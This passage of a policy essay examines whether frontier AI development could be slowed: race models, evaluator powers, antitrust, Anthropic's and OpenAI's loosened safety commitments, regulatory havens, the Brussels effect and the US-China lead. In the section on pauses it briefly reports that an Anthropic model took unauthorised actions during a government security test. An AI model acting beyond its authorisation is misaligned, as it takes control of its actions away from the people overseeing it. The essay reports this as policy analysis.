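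The race models mostly support the order of his first two steps. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could shorten the time in which a company can race in secret. The second step combines common safety standards with limits on speed. In Gan's model, a limit on speed removes most of the danger, but a common safety requirement alone leaves most of it in place. Companies would find it easier to agree on the standards and postpone the limits, but this might do little to slow the race.

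#### Would the extra time be useful?

Amodei says he saw little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research.

In Gan's model, a slowdown helps only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. If it did not grow, delay would make matters worse, since the world would spend longer with AI that was already dangerous. In his main example, Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes about 64% of the hazard at every later stage. He chose that figure to match the AI Futures Project's judgment about a possible safety regime, and nobody has measured the real one. Experiments on safety training show rapid improvement in some methods,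 but they measure refusals and reasoning scores, which may be weak evidence of progress in controlling far more capable systems.

#### Would evaluators have enough power?

Amodei compares the evaluators with government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay his company's stock market flotation.

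The point about penalties is a good one. Evaluators invited by a company can report what they find, but they can't make the company stop. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that reports could still help, because rivals can punish a cheater by speeding up, but doing so restarts the race. A regulator could fine the cheater without the others having to speed up. Amodei does want governments to require evaluators at other companies, so his disagreement with Karpf is partly about whether voluntary evaluators are a useful first step or a substitute for regulation.

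#### Is an agreement to slow down a cartel?

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a promise to improve products more slowly looks much like such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate*, lists output restrictions, market division and information exchange as the main legal concerns, and surveys reforms that could protect genuine safety cooperation. A Lawfare article argues that legal uncertainty already discourages leading developers from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a joint pause.

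Critics suspect that the industry has a different motive for requesting an exemption from competition law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a safety pact and a cartel both raise members' joint profits by limiting what members do. Gan's model has no prices, so the gain comes entirely from a better chance of avoiding catastrophe. But real companies that met regularly to discuss how fast to develop could also discuss prices.

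Gan thinks the law could distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim to have proved that an exemption would be harmless. A narrower solution is for Congress or a regulator to set the limit. The companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal, so they wouldn't need general permission to coordinate.

#### What would people lose by waiting?

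Amodei also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He has described losing his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, a one-year delay could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. Part of this harm is avoidable, because in Gan's model developers that do less research have more computing power for customers. A speed limit could therefore make existing AI more widely available while the next generation took longer.

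Neither Gan nor Fudenberg and Koh include AI's benefits to its users or the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone except the developers. The best pace for society could therefore be faster or slower than the best pace for the developers as a group. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is very unlikely and that the medical benefits are close should want a faster pace, while someone who cares a great deal about future generations should probably want a slower one.

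## What happens when only some developers or countries are bound?

A common rule slows every competitor, but if only one developer or government restrains itself, the others may overtake it. A leading developer that halted for a long time would probably lose its position, and the United States could lose its lead over China if it strictly limited the pace of its AI development. Existing promises and laws are much too mild to have either effect, and companies rarely move abroad to escape rules that are only moderately expensive to follow.

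### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

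Anthropic withdrew this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

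The current text, version 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest in early December. Some of its promises depend on what rivals do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
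| Every rival with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. The promises to delay also apply only when a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In July the company clarified that progress must actually speed up, so it would not count if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

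Conditional promises can still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms slow down together because each does so only while the other does. But those firms eventually see what their rival has built, whereas Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The decision angered many people who had trusted the company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about and say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", concluding that it is not a safe AI company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, since they include Nate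 Soares, who heads an institute that wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting it to go faster.

Calling the change quiet seems unfair, since Anthropic published the new text with a list of changes and an explanation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but he credits it for admitting this instead of silently breaking its promises. The more serious problem is that the old promise was valuable because it was unconditional. If a company withdraws such a promise as it becomes hard to keep, rivals and governments have less reason to rely on the next one.

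### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI kept its commitments, but in April 2025 it gave itself a way to loosen them. Under a new clause in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

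Fortune (2025) reported that critics quickly objected to the clause. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a careless newcomer's rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still keep its promise to be more protective than the newcomer. The condition about overall risk should prevent most of that fall, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the condition.

The clause is probably still in force. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious danger levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the framework in *Path to Astra* and linking to its April 2025 announcement. The company does not seem to have published a replacement since.

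Both companies now say the answer is a common rule. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards.

### Did the companies that paused fall behind?

Anthropic has paused training twice in the nine months since it dropped its promise to do so. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first pause, in the summer of 2026, when the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after one of its models took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. The second was the training delay it announced in November. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August it was still holding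 back its largest planned run.

Neither company dropped out of the leading group. But this is a weak test of the objection, because the summer pauses were short and happened at about the same time, so neither company had much chance to pull ahead of the other. A year-long halt by only one of them would be a much stronger test.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% at the market open after the November announcement. Investors evidently did not expect a disaster. However, weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have moved the price more than the delay did.

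Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic conceded in June that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports. That may be too pessimistic about safety, because in Gan's model, restraint by one of three developers still achieves more than a quarter of the risk reduction that a common limit would.

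One company's restraint can also spread. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and notes that these became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account. A written framework is much easier to copy than a halt in training, but the promise to stop also spread for a while. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

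### Do firms move to escape strict rules?

Governments similarly fear that a strict country will lose its industry to lax ones. Economists have tested this mainly on environmental rules, where the lax countries are called "pollution havens", and have usually found small effects.

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review | Small harm to trade, jobs and plant location in the short run, mostly in polluting and energy-intensive industries |
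| Branger and Quirion's 2014 review of 25 modelling studies | For every 100 tonnes of emissions cut under a climate policy, emissions elsewhere rise by 14 on average, with a usual range of 5 to 25 |
| Hanna's 2010 study of American multinationals | The Clean Air Act led regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9% |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' 2022 study of 1,122 companies | No evidence that Europe's carbon market moved emissions to other regions between 2007 and 2014 |

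The carbon market is a weak test of whether regulation drives industry abroad, because permits were cheap for most of that period and European governments gave many of them away to industries that might have left. Hanna found that some firms do respond to a stricter law, but most activity stayed where it was, because factories are expensive to move and firms also care about workers, suppliers and customers.

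A company can move a software test to another jurisdiction more easily than it can move a steelworks. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving cars that Uber was testing without a permit. Uber took its cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed the company and promised light regulation. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there, and the governor suspended the company's tests. The California permit would have cost $150, so a rule can drive away a firm that objects to the supervision involved, even when the fee is trivial.

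Whether a frontier AI developer can escape a rule by moving its work abroad depends largely on what triggers the rule. A developer can't escape Europe's AI Act by moving its offices, because the law applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU. A rule on training is easier to escape if it applies only to computers on a country's territory, since an American company could rent a data centre abroad and keep its researchers in San Francisco. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the rule to the company wherever it trains.

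### Which AI products reached Europe late?

A company can stay in a market with strict rules but delay a product there, as stent makers did in the United States. Several AI products have reached Europeans late or not at all.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
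| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers, as did that of Llama 4 in April 2025 | Privacy, according to press reports |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI gave no specific legal reason |

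Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises many American technology companies for the EU, intervened over both Bard and Meta AI. Apple blamed its delay in the EU on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to let rivals' products work with theirs. Companies have an interest in blaming laws they dislike. Apple's delay was also partly ordinary scheduling, since support for French, German and several other languages arrived worldwide in the same update as the EU release.

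There seems to be no clear public case of a company withholding a frontier model from the EU because of the AI Act's safety duties. Sora came late to the EU, but also to Britain, where the Act does not apply. The safety duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, after most of the delays to EU releases, so they have had less time to cause any.

These delays slowed the spread of AI in Europe, but probably not frontier progress. A developer that can skip a market for a few months has less reason to slow its research to comply with that market's rules.

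### When one market's rule spreads to the others

Sometimes firms instead apply the strictest large market's rule everywhere. Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect* because EU rules have so often spread this way. In 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights in Europe's data protection law to its customers worldwide, while Facebook changed its terms so that the law would not cover about 1.5 billion users outside Europe.

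Cost explains much of the difference. Suppose an AI developer has revenue of $10 billion, of which $2 billion comes from the EU, and the EU requires a filter that costs 0.5% of the revenue from any market where it is used. Filtering everywhere would cost $50 million. Filtering only in the EU would cost $10 million, plus perhaps $15 million to maintain a separate version, so the developer would filter only there. Now suppose the EU instead requires a change in training that costs $20 million. A separate EU model would need its own $140 million training run, so making the change for everyone would be much cheaper.

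Bradford lists five conditions for the effect, and frontier AI meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | Does frontier AI in the EU meet it? |
|---|---|
| The market is too valuable to abandon | Yes, so far. The leading American developers all sell there |
| The regulator can enforce its rules | Partly. The Commission gained its main powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026 |
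| The rules are stricter than elsewhere | Mostly, though the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses |
| The regulated activity can't easily move away | Yes for rules on sale, less so for rules on where training happens |
| Separate versions are impractical or too expensive | Often for training, but not for filters or individual features |

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is also mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. In May 2026, OpenAI published a single governance framework explaining how its practices meet both the European code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). This suggests that OpenAI does not keep a separate safety process for each market.

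This does not prove that the EU changed what OpenAI does. The company describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Lawmakers had borrowed heavily from companies' frameworks, so much of the influence went from the companies to the EU. Evidence of a Brussels effect would be a developer adding a test or safeguard worldwide that it had not planned before the EU required it.

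If the EU required an expensive change in training, American users would probably get it too, and every developer that wanted to sell in Europe would bear the cost. Developers that gave up European revenue or sold only in China would avoid it. So one region's rule can become close to a common rule, but it wouldn't reach every developer.

### Could American safety rules let China catch up?

In January 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Such estimates compare only released models, so they leave out any that companies in either country keep for internal use.

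China's rules do not seem to slow its leading developers much. The filing requirement delays public chatbots but exempts research. Chinese models gained on American ones throughout 2024, when China had a binding rule and the United States had almost none, though they might have gained faster without the rule. Chips are a more important constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were a problem. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after struggling to train it on Chinese-made chips, which officials had encouraged it to use.

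People who think American safety rules would endanger the country's lead over China argue that the lead is too short to risk. In 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", which Abiri quotes and disputes. People who hold this view also worry that a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI starts to improve itself, because the leader's advantage would then grow instead of fading.

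Abiri replies that the case for deregulation depends on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules seriously slow developers, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. His evidence against the first is strong for past models, which rivals matched within months, but it doesn't show what would happen with self-improving AI. He overstates his case against the second when he claims that regulated markets attract investment. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in American AI was $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure, although the United States had much lighter rules. Many other things explain that difference, but it gives little support to his claim.

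The effect on the lead depends mostly on the kind of rule. Nolan reports that Amodei has proposed making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Suppose that the lead is seven months, a new generation takes six months, all work on the next model stops during the wait, and Chinese developers keep their present pace.

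| American rule | Slowdown in American progress | Lead lost per year | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and audits that take up 1% of research effort | 1% | 4 days | 58 years |
| 14-day wait for each generation | 7% | 26 days | 8 years |
| 90-day wait for each generation | 33% | 4 months | 21 months |
| Speed limit that halves progress | 50% | 6 months | 14 months |

Current American laws belong in the first row, so they could not plausibly change the gap, but the strictest proposals in Congress could. The figures for the waiting periods are upper limits because some research would continue during them.

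Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The developers could use these exchanges to train their own models. If half of Chinese progress came from such imitation, slower American progress would slow China too, and every time in the last column would double. Safety rules that protect models against theft and copying could even lengthen the American lead.

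Amodei accepts that the United States should not let authoritarian governments build powerful AI first. He therefore wants to keep the restrictions on chip exports while American developers slow down, so that their lead gives them time for the extra safety work. This could work for a year or two, if the restrictions hold and Chinese developers do not find ways to manage with fewer chips. A longer slowdown would require China to slow down too.

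Some Chinese observers doubt American motives. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University, points out that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June, only days after it had reportedly filed to go public. Each side can easily suspect that the other wants a pause for its own advantage. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which requires much less trust than a shared limit on training.
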